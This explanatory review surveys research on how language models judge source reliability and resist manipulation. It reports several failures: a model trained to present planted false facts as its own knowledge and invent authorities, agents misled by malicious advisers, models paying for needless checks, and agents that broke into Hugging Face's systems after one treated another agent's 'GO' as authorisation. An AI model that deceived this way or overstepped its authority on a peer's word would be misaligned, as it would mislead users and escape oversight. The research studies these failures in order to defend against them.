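1. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, and on separate definitions that said whom each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did.
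2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions or answers.
3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when a definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second step rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so the first step had changed how it learned from later text. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

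Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how each training example slightly adjusts the model's parameters. After the first stage of training, an adjustment that helps the model predict a definition with the reliable tag may also help it answer questions about that person. Their measurements support this, but they don't consider the question settled. One puzzling result makes it hard to say that the model had simply learned that one tag means "true". When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one.

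The questions and answers served as an answer key for judging the tags. Ordinary training provides more text but no answer key. A source would then count as reliable if it helped predict what other sources wrote, so a source that shared a common error could earn more trust than one that corrected it.

A reliable tag can also mislead a model. When the researchers made the first tag right 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) found a similar danger in models trained on multiple-choice questions with an annotation next to one option. The more often the annotation had marked the correct option in training, the more the models followed it when it marked a wrong one. A source that planned to deceive a model later would therefore want to be accurate during training.

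Real source labels have so far served a more modest purpose than teaching models which sources to distrust. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned more efficiently when they saw each document's web address before its text. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Such grouping would be a first step towards keeping a record of each source, but the models still need a way to find out which groups are accurate.

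### Reading sources named in a prompt

A prompt can identify who is speaking, and ordinary models keep track of this to some extent. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false facts in a marked part of its prompt. When the model went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

Training can remove this habit. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. They wanted a model that would accept any fact they gave it, for use in safety tests. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the share of answers that used the false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The model sometimes invented authorities to support the fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. When challenged, it still abandoned the false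 fact more easily than models trained at length on a single fact. But a model that presents a source's claim as its own knowledge has lost the information it would need to blame the source later.

Language models can also take a speaker's motives into account, at least in simple cases. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models with a rational standard for learning from speakers who have interests of their own. According to Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the models in that study came close to this standard in controlled settings but did worse with realistic material such as online advertising. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, write that the models did better when the prompt drew attention to the speakers' motives.

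Other experiments state a source's reliability outright, so the model only has to use it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Each question appeared once by itself and ten more times with an added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X." For questions that a model had first answered correctly, the researchers counted how often it switched to a wrong option named in the prompt. The models switched 41.1% of the time when the prompt said an expert had chosen that option, and 12.5% when it said most people had.

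Switching can be reasonable, because the models had no information showing that the researchers had made up the expert's choice. When the expert's supposed choice was correct, accuracy rose from about 50% to 85%. How a model's behaviour changes with the stated reliability is more revealing.

| Model | Switched when the source was "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
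| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

On a question with ten options, a source that is right 90% of the time and errs at random should multiply the odds of its chosen option against any other by 0.9/(0.1/9), or 81, while one that is right 20% of the time should multiply them by only 2.25. Claude and Gemma switched answers far more often for the better source, as they should. Qwen's switching rate did not differ between the two sources, and GPT-5.4's barely did. GPT-5.4's small difference could be reasonable if it was very sure of its answers, but Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, which may have affected the results.

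In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) let three small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, reason before answering. They used small models so that they could ask each question hundreds of times and estimate the probability of every answer. They then added a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was correct.

On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the option it named by about the same factor whether the model had first thought that option likely or unlikely, which is consistent with Bayes' rule for a source of fixed reliability. But the factor depended little on how reliable the source was. The professor's hints had the largest effect, while the friend's and the dog's had almost identical effects.

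In another test, Guo and colleagues told two of the models how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing. A hint from a source that is never right should rule out the option it names. In both cases, both models became substantially more likely to choose the hinted option. They became less likely to choose it when the prompt said that the answer was *not* that option, so they could use negative information when it was stated directly. Attributing the hint to a malicious person or warning the models not to trust it reduced its effect but didn't remove it.

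One possible cause is training that rewards models for agreeing with users. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more strongly. The researchers couldn't check whether the same thing had happened to the three language models, because they had no access to the models' intermediate training stages.

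### Telling correction from manipulation

Outside such experiments, nobody tells a model how reliable a speaker is, and it has to judge from what the speaker says. A model that never changes its answer can't be manipulated in this way, but it can't be corrected either. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both on answers they had got right and on answers they had got wrong. They measured discrimination by

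d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often a model gives in when the user is right, F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong, and z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one model accepts 80% of corrections and 60% of manipulations, while another accepts 40% and 20%. The second looks much harder to fool, but d′ is 0.59 for both. It is more stubborn without being any better at telling the two apart.

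Only the two GPT-6 models in the study discriminated well. When users cited a published source that the models couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave in more readily and four became worse at discriminating. Stronger wording made little difference. Basta and colleagues also instructed models to change an answer only if they found an error when they rechecked it or the user offered something checkable. This instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave in, and improved discrimination in only one model.

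The models did better when they had a check that the user didn't control. In a second study, they acted as customer-support agents who could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had easily abandoned correct answers in the first study.

Robinson and colleagues tested *agents*, models that take actions to complete a task, on tasks where no such message was available. Six recent models had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose the best genuine offer among listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The advice came from another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer in every case. Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%.

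Being good at a task didn't reliably protect an agent. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on website tasks but by only 10 on coding tasks. Individual figures like these are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of them about websites.

The agents could often detect bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate from −1 to 1 how useful the suggested action would be, every model gave malicious advice a negative average rating and good advice a positive one. So at least part of the problem was that the models didn't act on their own assessments.

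Robinson and colleagues designed these tests after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Then another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, although the other agent had no power to authorise anything.

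### Keeping a record of advisers

An agent that deals with the same advisers repeatedly can learn from how their advice turns out. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) built an agent that does this with Bayes' rule. The agent plays simple games in which it can't see everything, and it isn't a language model. Its adviser recommends each action with a probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's value and λ is the adviser's quality. For three actions worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 recommends each a third of the time, while one with λ = 1 recommends the best action 67% of the time.

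The agent considers five possible values of λ, from 0 to 10, and updates its beliefs about λ and the game together, as Ruth did with the drug and the outlet. In a pursuit game where scores closer to zero are better, an agent without advice scored −10.7. With a poor adviser, an agent that followed every suggestion scored −13.7. The Bayesian agent scored −8.0 with the same adviser, matching an agent that knew the adviser's quality from the start. With a good adviser, the Bayesian agent scored −2.8.

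The agent didn't need verified feedback on each piece of advice, because it had a complete model of the game and could compare the advice with what it observed. Ruth has no such model of medicine. The advisers also shared the agent's goal. The agent could allow for random changes in their quality, but not for an adviser that changed in response to being trusted. An adviser that deliberately favoured bad actions would have a negative λ. The agent's list had no negative values, so it could at most conclude that such an adviser was guessing.

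Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, gave language models a similar record. Their system estimates how often each of six advisers is right on different kinds of question, and how often the model is right by itself. It then gives less weight to unreliable advisers, or ignores them all if the model would probably do better alone. To test it, the researchers replaced some of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on a harder group of tasks:

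| Share of misleading answers | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when reading all advice, without a record | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy with the record | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| How often the model with the record took advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

The choice of whether to take advice depends on T, the estimated reliability of the best adviser. If the model is right with probability κ by itself and ρ with trustworthy advice, and loses δ with untrustworthy advice, it should take advice when

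T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

If a model would be right 65% of the time alone and 85% of the time with trustworthy advice, and bad advice would lower its accuracy by 15 percentage points, it should follow advice only when the probability that the adviser is trustworthy exceeds 0.15/0.35, or 43%. A more capable model has less to gain from good advice, so its threshold should be higher.

The system learns only from verified answers, including the model's own, though Feng and colleagues report that it can form useful estimates even when few answers are verified. The advisers in the test didn't adapt. The experimenters set the share of wrong answers, so no adviser could build a good record and then start lying. Because the record distinguishes between kinds of question, it might expose an adviser that lied about just one subject, but only after someone had checked enough answers on that subject.

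Robinson and colleagues' remedy for bad advice doesn't need checked answers. The agent rates each suggestion, and the method uses these ratings to update an estimate of the adviser, which it weighs against the agent's own ability. Agents given malicious advice then succeeded about as often as they did without an adviser, and agents given good advice kept most of its benefit. The method works only as well as the agent's ratings, so it would rate an adviser highly if its bad suggestions looked good. The malicious adviser wrote new messages as each task unfolded and, in the website task, could see the agent's recent moves. But it had instructions to mislead from the start, so it never tried to earn trust first.

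A learner that knows how reliable a partner is must still decide how to act on that knowledge. Chu and Huang tested this decision separately with 324 scenarios, in which a model chose three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The prompt gave the costs and the rules governing the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. The seven models made the best choice between 80.9% and 99.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, and made all three choices correctly in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

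In one group of scenarios, the models' most common mistake was paying for checks that weren't worth the cost. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one of these scenarios, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their later losses by only 0.046. Many of the unnecessary checks couldn't have changed any later decision, whatever the result. When Chu and Huang supplied the correct probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, the models avoided some errors but made new ones.

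The models needed little feedback, at most a few results per scenario, because they didn't have to discover how their partners behaved. A few scenarios involved strategic communication, but most partners failed by chance, according to set rules. The models could read these rules in advance, whereas a manipulator would have no reason to disclose its own.
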